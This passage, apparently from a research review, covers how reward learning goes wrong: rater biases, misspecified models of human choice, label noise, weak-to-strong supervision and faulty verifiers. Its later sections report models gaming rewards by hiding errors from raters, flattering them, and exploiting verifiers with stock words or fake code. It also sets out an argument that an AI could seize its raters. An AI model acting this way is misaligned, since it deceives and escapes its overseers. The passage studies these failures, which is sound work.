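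After 1,000 training steps, when instructions emphasized the value, the models agreed inappropriately 39.9 percent of the time, compared with 36.9 percent under the opposite instructions. The gap had grown from 0.3 percentage points at step 10. The researchers had selected 20 values likely to cause this problem. With 20 randomly chosen values, the differences went in both directions.

### Raters who work under the same conditions

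Raters may also share a bias because of their working conditions. Kopteva and Hlynianyi-Zhuk's hypothesis, described earlier, is that raters under sustained stress come to favour immediate emotional validation. Raters who work for the same contractor and see the same distressing material may develop this preference together.

Such correlation also makes the bias harder to detect. If n raters work in a group and their judgments have correlation ρ, the number of labels must be divided by

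1 + (n − 1)ρ

to get the equivalent number of independent labels. With groups of 200 and a correlation of 0.1, 1,000 labels are worth only about 48. The margin of error for a share near one half then grows from about 3 percentage points to 14, so an analyst could easily miss a shift of 3 points. Checking the reward model against more labels from the same raters would not reveal the shift, because those labels contain it too.

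Kopteva and Hlynianyi-Zhuk propose auditing trained models' answers for traces of the bias. The audit uses 200 prompts, divided equally among traumatic events, loneliness, neutral requests for information, and borderline safety cases. For each prompt, auditors collect at least five answers per model and measure features such as how soon validation appears and the ratio of validation to practical advice. If the hypothesis is right, early and strong validation should be concentrated in the answers about trauma and loneliness. If a company had simply trained its model to be warm, validation should rise by a similar amount on every kind of prompt.

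No one has yet reported results from the audit, and a positive result would not show that stressed raters were the cause. The most direct test of that explanation is whether raters' preference for validation grows with their exposure to distressing material, but this requires records that only AI companies and their contractors have. Most public evidence of psychological strain comes from content moderation, not from comparing chatbot answers.

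### Removing one bias can strengthen another

A developer who knows that raters favour long answers can subtract a penalty for length. Lamparth and colleagues show that this can make the trained model worse in another way, an effect they call reward bias substitution.

For example, suppose a reward gives 1 point for each unit of length and 1 point for each unit of confidence. In the starting model's answers, both features follow bell curves with a variance of 1 and have a correlation of −0.5, because long answers tend to contain more caveats. With κ = 1, training raises each feature's average by that feature's weight plus the correlation times the other feature's weight, so confidence rises by 1 − 0.5 = 0.5. If the developer removes length from the reward and leaves the weight on confidence unchanged, confidence rises by 1, because rewarding length no longer lowers it.

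Lamparth and colleagues measured a similar effect in a real model. They trained Llama 3.2 3B against a standard reward model and subtracted λ points for every 100 tokens (the short pieces of text a language model reads and writes). Each figure in the table is an average over four training runs.

| Measure | No penalty | λ = 4 | λ = 8 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Average answer length (tokens) | 204 | 188 | 170 |
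| Stated confidence | 0.80 | 0.82 | 0.84 |
| Accuracy on open-ended factual questions | 56% | 52% | 41% |
| Accuracy on multiple-choice questions | 61% | 61% | 62% |
| Correct answers abandoned when challenged | 58% | 65% | 60% |

The penalty shortened the answers as intended, but at its higher setting the model became more confident and less accurate on open-ended questions. Multiple-choice accuracy held steady, so someone who checked only length and multiple-choice accuracy would have judged the change a success. Sycophancy, measured by how often the model gave up a correct answer when challenged, did not change significantly. The size of the drop in accuracy is uncertain because the 95 percent interval for open-ended accuracy at the higher penalty runs from 29 to 52 percent. Lamparth and colleagues suggest that the penalty discouraged hedging, which takes extra words, but they did not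 test this explanation directly.

A correction for length bias can also pass a check on the reward model but fail when the scores are used to choose answers. Lamparth and colleagues tested a published method that removes the relationship between reward and length across a whole collection of answers. Averaged over five reward models, the size of the correlation fell from 0.32 to 0.04. But when a reward model chooses the best of 64 answers to one prompt, only the correlation within those 64 answers matters, and its average size rose slightly, from 0.10 to 0.12. On a set of mathematics problems, accuracy with one of the reward models fell from 71.5 to 67.9 percent.

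Lamparth and colleagues also prove that no score computed only on a fixed set of test answers can always distinguish a successful correction from a harmful one, even if the true quality of every answer is known. Their proof constructs four starting models for which the test data are identical but the same correction leads to different outcomes after training. To tell the outcomes apart, a developer has to examine the answers that models write after training with and without the correction, and measure other biases as well as the targeted one. They surveyed 30 published methods and found none that had been reported with all of this evidence. They recommend testing each correction with at least two starting models and tracking length, confidence and sycophancy. Even then, the test can rule out substitution only among the features the developer chose to measure.

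## Inferring goals with a wrong model of human choice

A reward model learns from raters who compare answers. Inverse reinforcement learning (IRL) is more general and infers what people value from anything they do, such as driving or shopping. In ordinary reinforcement learning, a programmer supplies a reward function and an algorithm finds behaviour that earns a high total reward. In IRL, an algorithm called the learner starts from the behaviour and looks for a reward function that would explain it.

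The learner needs a behavioural model, which is the assumed rule by which a person's values produce choices. Under the usual one, better options are exponentially more likely:

P(a) ∝ e^(βQ(a))

Q(a) is the total reward the person can expect after action a, and β measures how reliably the person picks the better action. Choices are random when β is 0 and become nearly perfect as β grows. Researchers call this model Boltzmann rationality or noisy rationality. With two options and β = 1, it is the Bradley–Terry model. Skalse and Abate (2022), in *Misspecification in Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, name two other common models. One assumes that people always act optimally, and the other that they seek reward while keeping their actions as varied as possible.

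### Five now or twelve later

Suppose a person can choose between a reward they value at 5, available now, and one they value at 12, available after three periods. The person divides the value of a delayed reward by 1 + delay, a pattern called hyperbolic discounting, so the second reward is worth only 12/4 = 3 to them at the moment of choice. The first reward is worth 2 points more, and if β = 1, the person takes it 88 percent of the time.

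A learner that does not know these values and assumes people ignore delay will infer that the first reward is worth 2 points more than the second, when it is actually worth 7 points less. The patient choices are consistent with the learner's model, which predicts that someone with a 2-point preference will pick the other option by mistake 12 percent of the time.

The learner's confidence grows quickly. Suppose it considers only two possibilities: the first reward is better by 2 points, or the second is. Each impatient choice multiplies the odds in favour of the first reward by e², or about 7.4, and each patient choice divides them by the same factor. After nine impatient choices and one patient one, the odds are about nine million to one. Trimming the worst-fitting choices would remove the patient ones, just as it removed the votes for the candid answer in the flattery example. An assistant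 relying on the inferred values would give the person the 5 even when both rewards were available immediately.

Varying the delays would reveal the problem. If both rewards move two periods further away, the first counts for 5/3 and the second for 12/6, so the person now takes the second reward 58 percent of the time. A model without discounting predicts the same split in both situations. A model in which every period of delay shrinks a reward by the same percentage also fails, because moving both rewards equally far away would never change which one counts for more.

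### What the learner can misjudge

In a 2017 post on IRL, Steinhardt and Evans describe errors that can arise when the learner has a wrong model of a person's available actions, information or long-term plans. If the model includes an action that the person could not take, the learner may infer that the person chose not to take it. If the model wrongly assumes that someone walking to a café knows it has closed, the learner may infer that they want a walk instead of a drink. Someone who takes an ineffective drug may believe that it works, may have picked up the wrong pill, or may want its side effects, and each explanation implies different preferences.

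Long-term plans make goals harder to infer because the payoff may come long after the effort. Steinhardt and Evans simulated a person, Alice, who has nine days to finish a tedious task and puts it off until the last day. One learner modeled Alice as rational apart from random noise. After six days, it assigned a very high probability to her caring less about finishing than about avoiding the work. When she finished on day nine, its estimate returned almost to where it had started, because its model could fit the whole sequence only if her choices were very noisy. A second learner, which allowed for hyperbolic discounting, never assigned a high probability to her not caring about finishing.

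Checking how well a model predicts behaviour may not catch such mistakes. If someone does 99 days of boring work to reach a goal on day 100, a model in which the person enjoys boring work predicts 99 percent of the days correctly. A model that includes the goal but gets a few details wrong could easily score lower.

The learner can also misjudge which options a person considered. Freedman, Shah and Dragan (2020), in *Choice Set Misspecification in Reward Inference*, give the example of a shopper who notices only the expensive, brightly packaged peanuts and overlooks a cheaper pack that contains more. Under the exponential rule, a person who considers only one option chooses it with probability 1 whatever it is worth, so the purchase reveals nothing about the shopper's tastes. A learner that assumes the shopper compared both packs will infer that the shopper likes bright packaging, high prices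 and fewer peanuts.

Freedman and colleagues simulated this error in small grid worlds, where a person demonstrates a route and a learner infers what the person wants. The table gives the average reward lost compared with a learner that knows the person's real options, so a negative number is a gain.

| Options the learner assumes | Was the best option open to the person? | Average loss |
|---|---|---|
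| Only some of the real ones | Yes | 0.04 |
| All the real ones and some extra | Yes | −0.04 |
| Some real and some extra | Yes | −0.001 |
| All the real ones and some extra | No | 0.23 |
| Some real and some extra | No | 2.06 |

The median loss was zero in every row, so the averages reflect a minority of cases. The largest loss in the last row was 24.7. The worst cases arise when a person picks the less bad of two bad routes, and the learner's list includes that route and several better ones but not the worse one. The person then appears to have chosen the worst route available, and the learner infers the opposite of what the person wants. Freedman and colleagues suggest giving the learner too many options rather than too few, which makes this reversal less likely. Doing so does not prevent errors like the peanut one, which belongs in the fourth row.

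### Raters who see only part of the work

Raters of AI systems can have the same problem of limited information. Suppose an AI agent repairs programs, and a rater reads its reports without running the programs. The rater prefers a clean report to an error message by 3 points, and knows that 60 percent of clean reports describe programs that work. The 3 points are then an average over two outcomes:

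0.6u + 0.4v = 3

Here u is the value of a working program and v is the value of a broken program with a clean report, both measured relative to an openly reported failure. The labels fit u = 5 and v = 0, which would mean the rater cares only whether the program works. They fit u = 3 and v = 3 equally well, which would mean the rater cares only how the report looks.

A learner that assumes the rater saw everything will give a hidden failure the full 3 points. Training on that reward would encourage the agent to hide its errors, even if the rater made no mistakes and was never swayed by tone. More labels on the same kind of report would not separate u from v, but labels on a second kind could, if the rater knows that the second kind is right 90 percent of the time. The second kind's lead over an error message would be 4.5 points if the rater cares about working programs and 3 if the rater cares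 only about appearances. The learner can use this difference only if it knows how reliable the rater believes each kind of report to be.

### When the wrong model costs more than the bias

In *Human irrationality*, Chan, Critch and Dragan (2021) measured how much a wrong behavioural model matters. They used simulated people because nobody knows a real person's true reward function. They gave these simulated people biases such as short-sightedness, optimism, loss aversion and an exaggerated sense of control, each at several strengths. For each bias, they compared a learner given the correct model of the bias with one that modelled the person as noisily rational.

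They scored each learner by log loss, which is minus the logarithm of the probability the learner gives to the true reward function. If four reward functions start out equally likely, the loss before seeing any behaviour is log 4, or 1.39. A learner that ends up giving the true one a 10 percent probability has a loss of 2.30, so it would have done better to ignore the data.

Learners that assumed noisy rationality sometimes did worse than this starting point. The harm from using the wrong model was much larger than the differences in performance between biases when the learner modelled them correctly. In many cases, a learner that knew the type of bias but not its strength did much better than one that assumed noisy rationality. Confusing two forms of short-sightedness did less harm than ignoring short-sightedness.

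The delayed-reward example shows why the type of bias can matter more than its exact strength. Suppose the learner observes many choices at both sets of delays and fits values u and w to the two rewards. With the true discounting rule, the leads are

u − w/4 = 2

u/3 − w/6 = −1/3

and the only solution is u = 5 and w = 12. The next table repeats the calculation for other assumed rules. For the model without discounting, it uses equal numbers of choices at each set of delays.

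| Assumed value of a delayed reward | First reward | Second reward |
|---|---|---|
| Full value | 0.6 more than the second | – |
| Value / (1 + delay/2) | 8.2 | 15.6 |
| Value / (1 + delay), the true rule | 5 | 12 |
| Value / (1 + 2 × delay) | 3.7 | 11.8 |

All three discounting rules put the rewards in the right order, even when the assumed strength is off by a factor of two.

A bias that the learner models correctly can even make a person's preferences easier to infer. Someone who ignored delay would always choose by the 7-point difference, whatever the delays, so their choices would never reveal the separate values 5 and 12. Chan and colleagues found a similar effect in a driving simulation with four possible reward functions. The drivers who planned furthest ahead behaved much the same whatever their preferences, so the learner could do no better than guess. Drivers with a short planning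 horizon swerved off the road to overtake if they cared enough about speed, and merged normally otherwise. With the shortest horizon, the learner typically gave the true reward function a probability of about 50 percent, compared with 25 percent for guessing. Chan and colleagues also tested small random environments, where every type of bias except loss aversion was, at some strength, more informative than perfect rationality.

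These results come from small simulated environments, and the benefit depends on knowing the bias. They are much stronger evidence that a wrong model can do serious harm than that developers can find the right one.

### Behaviour fits many pairings of values and biases

A learner could try to infer a person's biases and values together, but Armstrong and Mindermann (2017), in *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents*, prove that behaviour alone cannot determine both. (This is Stuart Armstrong, not the econometrician cited earlier.) They model a person as a reward function R and a planner p, which turns any reward function into behaviour. The learner sees only the behaviour p(R). Any behaviour is compatible with any reward function, because one possible planner produces that behaviour whatever the reward.

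In the delayed-reward example, the person may value the rewards at 5 and 12 and discount them hyperbolically. Someone who values them at −5 and −12 and consistently tries to do as badly as possible would make the same choices. Varying the delays cannot distinguish these two people, because they behave identically in every situation. This is a failure of identification, which remains even if the learner has complete knowledge of what the person would do.

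The second explanation sounds absurd, so a natural response is to prefer simpler explanations. Armstrong and Mindermann measure simplicity by the length of the shortest computer program that generates an explanation, and argue that this does not solve the problem:

1. Reversing both the values and the planner takes only a short instruction, so the reversed explanation is about as simple as the original.
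2. Any explanation must contain enough information to generate the person's behaviour.
3. Some useless explanations contain little else. One says that the person has no preferences and just follows a fixed pattern. Another says that the person values every action for its own sake and never makes a mistake. No explanation can be much simpler than these.
4. A sensible explanation also has to say which actions are mistakes and how large they are, so it is probably longer.

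The first three steps hold for any programming language that can express a few basic operations briefly. The fourth is a conjecture, and the evidence offered for it is that people disagree about what counts as rational.

Steinhardt and Evans give a less artificial example of the same difficulty, in which a man named Bob would keep smoking even if an effective treatment were available. The theory that Bob values smoking predicts his behaviour accurately in many imagined situations, and so does the theory that he is addicted and does not value it. People use what they know about addiction to choose between these theories.

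Armstrong and Mindermann call such additional beliefs normative assumptions. One is that choices made after careful thought reflect a person's values better than hasty ones do. Another is that preferences between two distant rewards are more trustworthy than preferences when one reward is within reach, which would favour the 12 in the delayed-reward example. People often agree about when others are acting irrationally, so they must already share some such assumptions. The theorem shows that values can't be learned from behaviour with no assumptions about the planner, but it doesn't establish how few assumptions are enough.

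Varied data are much more useful if the learner already knows the behavioural model. *Partial Identifiability and Misspecification in Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Skalse and Abate, 2024) describes earlier work that narrowed the range of possible reward functions by combining observations from several environments. It also cites an attempt to learn people's biases from data in a separate first step, which ran into serious practical difficulties.

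### How wrong the model can be

No behavioural model is exactly right, so it matters which errors a learner can tolerate. Skalse and Abate (2022) answer this question for unlimited data. Suppose the learner assumes noisy rationality and only needs a reward function with the same optimal behaviour as the true one. It succeeds for every true reward function if the person takes each action with positive probability and takes the best action most often. Subject to some technical conditions, it can fail if the person's behaviour breaks this rule.

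The person's mistakes can therefore be frequent and uneven. Someone who takes the best of three routes 40 percent of the time and the others 35 and 25 percent of the time still meets the condition. The impatient person in the delayed-reward example does not, because they choose the worse option more often.

A learner may also need to rank all possible courses of action correctly, for instance when an AI system cannot find the best one. Under this standard, noisy rationality tolerates only a wrong value of β. The model that assumes perfect behaviour tolerates no errors under either standard.

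None of the three standard models is robust to a wrong discount rate. In 2022, Skalse and Abate wrote that a discount rate close to the true one would "presumably" still give similar optimal behaviour, and left the question for later. In *Quantifying the Sensitivity of Inverse Reinforcement Learning to Misspecification* (2024), they prove that similar behaviour is not guaranteed, however small the error.

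The proof uses rewards that cancel. Suppose the learner assumes that each step multiplies the value of future rewards by 0.91. It can add to the reward function a bonus of 910 for entering a certain room and a penalty of 1,000 for leaving it one step later. The discounted penalty is 0.91 × 1,000 = 910, so the two cancel and the predicted behaviour does not change. Observed behaviour therefore cannot rule out this reward function. But if the true factor is 0.90, the discounted penalty is only 900, and every visit gives a net reward of 10 points. If the person's real rewards are around 1 point, an AI system that used the learned reward with the true factor would keep returning to the room.

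The learner would not necessarily choose such a reward function. Skalse and Abate note that restricting the learner to a narrower set of reward functions may avoid the problem, as long as the set includes the true one. They also leave open whether a similar result holds for people who discount hyperbolically.

Skalse and Abate prove a second negative result for any behavioural model in which small changes to the reward function cause small changes in behaviour, as under noisy rationality. No such model can guarantee that a slight error in predicted behaviour leads to only a small error in the inferred reward. For example, someone who chooses A over B 50.5 percent of the time seems to prefer A, but lowering that figure by one percentage point would suggest a preference for B. Their measure of the distance between reward functions ignores the overall size of the rewards, so it counts reversing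 even a very weak preference as the largest possible error.

### A case for better models

Hong, Bhatia and Dragan (2022) reach a more hopeful conclusion in *On the Sensitivity of Reward Inference to Misspecified Human Models*, but they begin with a negative result. They show that when actions vary continuously, it is possible to construct, for any data set, a person who behaves almost exactly as the learner assumes but whose true reward function is very far from the one the learner infers.

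In their illustration, a person picks a number between 0 and 1, and a single unknown parameter θ, also between 0 and 1, determines which numbers earn the most. If the recorded choice is near 1, the standard model gives an estimate of θ near 1. But suppose a person whose θ is almost 0 is a billion times more likely than the model predicts to pick a number extremely close to the recorded one. If the range of these numbers is narrow enough, this quirk barely changes the person's overall behaviour, but it makes θ near 0 by far the best explanation of the recorded choice.

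This construction places the bias exactly where the data happen to fall, which is unlikely in practice. Hong and colleagues rule it out by requiring strong log-concavity. This means that the logarithm of each action's probability, as a function of the reward parameters, must curve downward at a rate of at least some constant c. Roughly, if raising a reward makes an action less attractive, raising it further cannot make the action attractive again. They also assume that the true behavioural model would identify the reward parameters uniquely. They then prove that

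average squared error in the reward parameters ≤ (2/c) × average error in the behavioural model

The error in the behavioural model is the Kullback–Leibler divergence between the person's real choices and the choices the model assumes, averaged over the situations the person encounters. Halving this divergence halves the upper limit on the squared error in the inferred goals, which reduces the limit on the typical error by about 30 percent.

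The bound can be too loose to be useful. Hong and colleagues derive a limit on the behavioural error when the assumed discount factor is wrong. With four possible actions, rewards of at most 1, a true factor of 0.89 and an assumed factor of 0.90, this limit is about 7.3. By comparison, the divergence between always taking one action and choosing among all four at random is only 1.4.

Hong and colleagues' experiments are more encouraging than the bound. In simulated navigation tasks, small errors in the behavioural model led to small errors in the inferred reward. They also collected data from ten people playing Lunar Lander, a game about steering a spacecraft onto a landing pad. The players misjudged gravity and often crashed before they had moved far enough sideways. The learner inferred the pad's position from this behaviour, and its estimate steadily improved as they moved its behavioural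 model from near-perfect play towards the way people actually played.

This was a fairly easy test, because the unknown reward was a single number and the most accurate behavioural model came from recordings of the same players. It does not show that researchers could build such a model for values that nobody can check.

Skalse and Abate (2024) object to the assumptions behind the positive result. In most real problems, many reward functions fit the data equally well, so the parameters are not unique. Hong and colleagues themselves describe a simple navigation task that violates log-concavity. The two groups also measure error differently. Two very weak preferences in opposite directions are close together by Hong and colleagues' measure and as far apart as possible by Skalse and Abate's.

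Which measure is more useful depends on how the AI system will use the learned reward. A reversed preference between two nearly equal options does little harm if the system only chooses between those options. It can do much more harm in a new environment where small differences in reward accumulate, and Hong and colleagues acknowledge that such environments exist.

### When the choice rule is unknown

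Recent work on preference labels drops part of the behavioural model. Kallus (2025), in *Semiparametric Preference Optimization*, assumes that the probability of choosing one answer over another depends only on the difference between their rewards:

P(A preferred to B) = Φ(r(A) − r(B))

Here Φ can be any curve that never falls as the difference grows, whereas the Bradley–Terry model requires one particular S-shaped curve. One method Kallus proposes finds the best-fitting curve for each candidate language model, then selects the candidate that makes the labels most probable. The selected model approaches the best achievable language model as the data grow, provided that the best achievable model is among the candidates and certain other conditions hold.

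Comparisons among three or more answers make this possible. If A leads B by 1 point and B leads C by 1 point, A must lead C by 2. If a curve stretched some differences more than others, the leads would no longer add up this way, so comparisons that are varied enough determine the rewards except for their overall scale and a constant for each prompt. The constants do not matter, and a limit on how far training may move the language model from its starting point sets the scale.

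This flexibility also handles some corrupted labels. Random flips at a constant rate below one half make the curve flatter but never make it decrease, so the developer no longer has to know the flip rate.

*Sign-SZPO* (2025) avoids the curve in another way, by estimating only which of two courses of action has the higher reward, not how much higher it is.

Neither approach corrects a bias that changes which option people usually choose. In the delayed-reward example, the two rewards always differ in value by 7 points, yet the person takes the better one 12 percent of the time at one set of delays and 58 percent at the other. No single curve can give both percentages for the same difference. Likewise, if raters share a preference for a confident tone, the learned reward would keep it.

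## Whether large networks average out rater errors

Neural networks can classify images accurately even after training on labels that are mostly wrong. People cite this result when debating whether large models will also average out the errors of human raters.

In *Deep Learning is Robust to Massive Label Noise*, Rolnick, Veit and colleagues (2017) diluted three standard image collections by adding a fixed number of randomly labelled images for each correctly labelled one, then tested the trained network on clean data. The table shows the highest dilution for each collection. The third column includes random labels that are correct by chance.

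| Images | Random labels per correct one | Labels that are right | Labels naming any one wrong class | Test accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST (ten handwritten digits) | 100 | 10.9% | 9.9% | 91% |
| CIFAR-10 (ten kinds of object) | 10 | 18.2% | 9.1% | 85% |
| ImageNet (1,000 kinds of object) | 5 | 16.8% | 0.1% | 70% |

The ImageNet figure counts an answer as right if the true class is among the network's top five guesses. Larger networks were more robust. On the digits at 100 to 1, the simplest network reached only 40 percent accuracy.

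A lead of one percentage point can be enough because of how the training penalty works. For images of one digit, let qₖ be the share of labels that name class k, and pₖ the probability the network gives to that class. The average penalty is

−Σ qₖ log pₖ

which is smallest when every pₖ equals qₖ. The network's answer is the class with the highest probability, so with enough data it gives the most common label. Accuracy falls in practice because a limited sample shows the shares only roughly. When Rolnick and colleagues replaced the random labels with their exact average effect on the penalty, accuracy no longer fell as the noise increased.

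Averaging out random errors takes more data. On the digits, reaching 90 percent accuracy took about 2,000 correct labels when each came with 10 random ones, and 10,000 when each came with 50. The total rose from 22,000 labels to 510,000, a factor of 23. The right label's lead shrank from 1/11 of the labels to 1/51, a factor of about 4.6, whose square is 21.5. The data needed therefore grows roughly as the inverse square of the lead, about the same rate as for randomly flipped preference labels.

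Rolnick and colleagues also tried errors that favoured particular wrong digits. With 20 noisy labels for each correct one, they gradually raised the share of one wrong label until it was as common as the right one. Accuracy stayed close to its level under evenly spread noise until the two were almost tied. It made little difference whether networks easily confuse the favoured digit with the right one. The experiment stopped at the tie, but the penalty formula implies that a network would learn the wrong label once it became the most common. The errors also depended only on the digit, not on the individual image, and no adversary chose them.

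*Deep Learning is Provably Robust to Symmetric Label Noise* (Priebe, Huang and colleagues, 2022) proves a matching result for errors spread evenly among K classes. Certain networks approach the best possible accuracy as long as less than (K − 1)/K of the labels are wrong. The limit is 90 percent for ten classes, but only 50 percent for two, as with preference labels. In the earlier example, where 70 of 100 raters chose the flattering answer, a network would therefore learn the wrong one.

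### Why a slightly wrong reward might matter

Eliezer Yudkowsky argued in 2022 that raters' errors are dangerous because they are "regular, compactly describable, predictable". The best predictor of their ratings will therefore predict the errors too, and will give higher scores to the cases that fool people. The argument is point 20 in a list of reasons to expect advanced AI to kill everyone, published on the website of MIRI, the research institute he co-founded. He adds a claim about optimization, that perfectly learning and perfectly maximizing whatever produces the ratings would kill the raters.

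Eli Tyre, another writer on AI risk, accepts that ratings would be biased but asks why a reward that is slightly off in a predictable direction should be catastrophic. In *On the lethality of biased human reward ratings*, the AI safety researcher John Wentworth answers that a reward is harmless if it is approximately right everywhere. A short calculation supports him. If the learned score of every option is within η of its true value, the option with the highest score has a true value at most 2η below the best available, because the scores can overrate the chosen option and underrate the best one by at most η each.

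A small average error does not prevent a search for the highest score from choosing a very bad option. Suppose a million options have correct scores between 0 and 9, except for one that is worth −100 and scores 10. The average error is about 0.0001. Someone who picks the highest-scoring of ten random options will pick the bad one about once in 100,000 tries, but someone who picks the highest-scoring of all million will pick it every time.

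Wentworth thinks human ratings are wildly wrong in many situations and that milder errors already occur in everyday life. His example is a theme park visitor who spends 95 percent of the day in queues but remembers mostly the rides. Tyre replied that training would punish an AI for actions such as seizing its raters. Wentworth answered that an AI trained in simulation could learn a different rule from the same punishments. Seizing simulated people earns a bad rating from the real raters who are watching, so the AI avoids it. Outside the simulation, seizing the real raters would produce good ratings, so an AI following the same rule would seize them.

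Tyre was not fully convinced, because a network might learn a simple rule against harming people before it could model the rating process in any detail, and keep some of that rule. Wentworth also separated point 20 from the question of whether training produces an AI that pursues ratings at all. Point 20 is about what happens if an AI optimizes hard for ratings, and it does not rule out an AI that learns a good concept of happiness from labelled examples and acts on it.

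Zack Davis, a blogger who takes AI risk seriously, defended a more hopeful view through Simplicia, the optimist in a fictional dialogue. Simplicia points out that language models get most of their abilities from predicting human text, and that a penalty for straying from the starting model limits how much feedback training then changes them. Such a model might flatter its raters without trying to bribe or threaten them. She cites a 2020 experiment on writing summaries by Stiennon and colleagues. As they weakened the penalty, the reward model's scores kept rising, while people's preference for the summaries rose at first and then fell.

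Wentworth wrote some of the replies by Doomimir, the dialogue's pessimist, and noted that he would not necessarily say all of it himself. Writing as Doomimir, he objects that the summary experiment measured quality by human ratings, so it could not detect errors in the ratings themselves. Doomimir also argues that pretraining makes raters easier to exploit, because internet text contains so much information about how people judge.

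Davis had asked how Yudkowsky's point 20 fits with the image experiments. Wentworth, now speaking for himself, thought the experiments supported Yudkowsky if they showed anything. He read the digits graph as showing that accuracy fell from nearly 90 percent to about 50 when the most common wrong label became as common as the right one. Another commenter replied that a wrong label on a large minority of examples is also a regular, easily described error, and that it had done almost no harm.

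That reply is correct for a classifier, which outputs only its top answer. A reward model's scores depend on the share of labels favoring each answer, so errors in a minority of labels still shrink the better answer's lead, as random flips did. A second flaw in the reward can then reverse the ranking even if it is smaller than the original lead.

### Strong models trained by weak ones

To study such errors, researchers need a task where they know the right answers and the raters do not. Burns, Izmailov and colleagues (2023), in *Weak-to-Strong Generalization*, created one at OpenAI by using a small language model in place of the human raters. They trained the small model on correct labels, had it label new examples, and trained a much larger model from the GPT-4 family on those labels. They then compared this student with the same large model trained on correct labels, using the measure

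share of gap recovered = (student − supervisor) / (ceiling − supervisor)

The ceiling is the accuracy of the large model trained on correct labels. If the supervisor scores 60 percent, the student scores 75 and the ceiling is 90, the student has recovered half the gap between the supervisor and the ceiling.

Students almost always beat their supervisors. On 22 language tasks they recovered more than 20 percent of the gap even with very weak supervisors, and the largest students often recovered more than 50 percent. On chess puzzles they recovered from about zero with the smallest supervisors to over 40 percent when student and supervisor were close in size. They did worst on the task most like the one at issue, predicting which ChatGPT answers people prefer, where they usually recovered about 10 percent.

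Larger students also copied fewer of their supervisors' mistakes, even though training rewarded copying. This counts against a simple version of Yudkowsky's claim, in which a more capable learner always reproduces more of the raters' errors. Wentworth estimated from the graphs that in a typical case the student was wrong 34 percent of the time, and he attributed 28 of those 34 percentage points to copying. A commenter objected that both models get hard questions wrong, so some of the shared mistakes would have occurred even with correct labels. The objection is sound, particularly because most of the tasks had only two possible answers, so whenever both models were wrong, they gave the same answer.

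The squared-error case shows which mistakes a student can shed. Write the supervisor's labels as f + e, where f is the truth and e the error. Suppose the student can represent f and any weighted sum of certain patterns, and has unlimited data. Its best fit keeps the part of e made of those patterns, e₁, and drops the rest, e₂. The two parts are at right angles, so

student's squared error = |e₁|² = |e|² − |e₂|²

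If the supervisor's squared error is 10 and the student cannot represent 7 of it, the student's error is 3. A student that could represent every pattern in the errors would remove none of them. The reduction in error equals the squared disagreement between student and supervisor. *The Capabilities and Limitations of Weak-to-Strong Generalization* (2025) proves a related result for models that output probabilities.

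Burns and colleagues tested this with a set of science questions. They gave the supervisor only some of the numerical features that the student used, so the student could reproduce the supervisor's answers exactly. The student did hardly any better than the supervisor. They also made equally accurate labels by flipping correct ones at random, and students trained on these scored much higher than the labels. Finally, they added random flips to the labels of a supervisor that the student could imitate. The student recovered roughly the accuracy that this supervisor had before the flips, which showed that training had averaged out the random errors and kept the systematic ones.

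"Weak-to-Strong Generalization" compared several kinds of error at the same overall rate on ordinary language tasks, including random flips and wrong labels on the longest questions. Results varied widely by kind of error, and students picked up the length-based errors much faster than a weak model's natural mistakes. In the most extreme test, each question included a sentence giving the supervisor's opinion of the answer, so the student could match the labels just by repeating it. On average, the share of the performance gap recovered between the weak supervisor and a strong model trained on correct labels fell from about 20 percent to 0.2 percent. A sycophantic chatbot can take a similar shortcut by repeating opinions that users state.

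The timing of the errors gives some support to both Tyre and Wentworth. When the supervisor was much weaker than the student, the student's true accuracy often rose at first, then fell before the student had seen all the data once. The student seems to have learned the intended task before it learned the supervisor's mistakes. On the language tasks, stopping training when accuracy peaked recovered another 15 percent of the gap, but finding the peak required correct labels.

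Burns and colleagues found a partial remedy that needs no correct labels. They added a term to the training loss that rewards the student for confident predictions, even when these contradict the supervisor. With the smallest supervisor and the largest student, this raised the median share of the performance gap recovered on language tasks from about 25 to nearly 80 percent. The added term sometimes made results worse, and when the questions contained the supervisor's opinion, the student recovered only about 5 percent of the gap.

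They warned that their results might be too optimistic. Large models learn from so much human writing that they may imitate human mistakes much more easily than a small model's. The pretraining text had probably also covered many of the test tasks, which would make the right answers easier to bring out.

Later theory explains some of the gains and their limits. Moniri and Hassani (2025), in *On the Mechanisms of Weak-to-Strong Generalization*, show that a student can learn easy features from its teacher and supply harder ones from its own pretraining. Oliveira and Paquette (2026), in *Quadratic Weak-to-Strong Generalization in Random Feature Networks via Random Matrix Theory*, show that in simple two-layer networks the student's error is, in the best case, proportional to the square of the teacher's, so reducing the teacher's error to a tenth reduces the student's to a hundredth. In other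 cases the student does not improve on the teacher. *Accuracy Is Not Value* (2026) argues that a supervisor's accuracy alone does not determine how much a particular student gains from it.

### Errors that a model can seek out

In all these experiments, the examples were fixed before training began. In reinforcement learning, however, the model writes the answers that are scored. A scoring error that affects few answers at first can affect nearly all of them later if the model learns to write answers that trigger it.

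*Delay, Plateau, or Collapse* (Egashira, Vero and colleagues, 2026) demonstrated this with arithmetic problems. A program called a verifier gave each answer a reward of 1 if it was correct and 0 if not, and the researchers introduced known kinds of errors into these rewards. Random errors slowed learning but had little effect on the final score. A rule that rejected correct answers in a certain format had the same result, because the model learned to avoid that format.

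Accepting bad answers did more damage. When the verifier accepted any answer containing the word "Certainly", the model began its answers with that word, mostly kept reasoning correctly, and stopped improving at a mediocre level. When the word was "python", the model wrote imitation code followed by an invented result. Accuracy in the "python" test was 0.6 percent, compared with 85.6 percent under a correct verifier, according to *Checking the Checkers* (Gupta and Joshi, 2026), a survey of 58 studies.

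The initial error rate did not predict these outcomes. Training could collapse even when the verifier accepted very few wrong answers at the start. In one comparison, a verifier with a lopsided pattern of errors caused a collapse, while one with more errors in a symmetrical pattern caused only a plateau.

For random errors, a simple quantity does predict the direction of learning:

J = P(reward | correct answer) − P(reward | wrong answer)

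Training improves the model when J is positive, stalls when J is zero and makes the model worse when J is negative. If each reward has probability ε of being flipped, J equals 1 − 2ε, the same factor that shrank the majority in preference labels. In one study that Gupta and Joshi describe, a model's score on a mathematics test rose from 5 to 72 percent even though the rewards for 40 percent of the questions were reversed, compared with 76 percent when none were. The rule doesn't always hold, since another model collapsed when only 30 percent were reversed.

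Models also learn to exploit errors that nobody introduced deliberately. In one case in the survey, a language model acting as judge tended to accept answers that opened like a piece of reasoning. After another model was trained against this judge, 94 percent of that model's outputs consisted of the words "Thought Process:". With a different judge, five of ten training runs on mathematics problems collapsed, mostly into empty answers that the judge accepted.

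### How hard the reward is pushed

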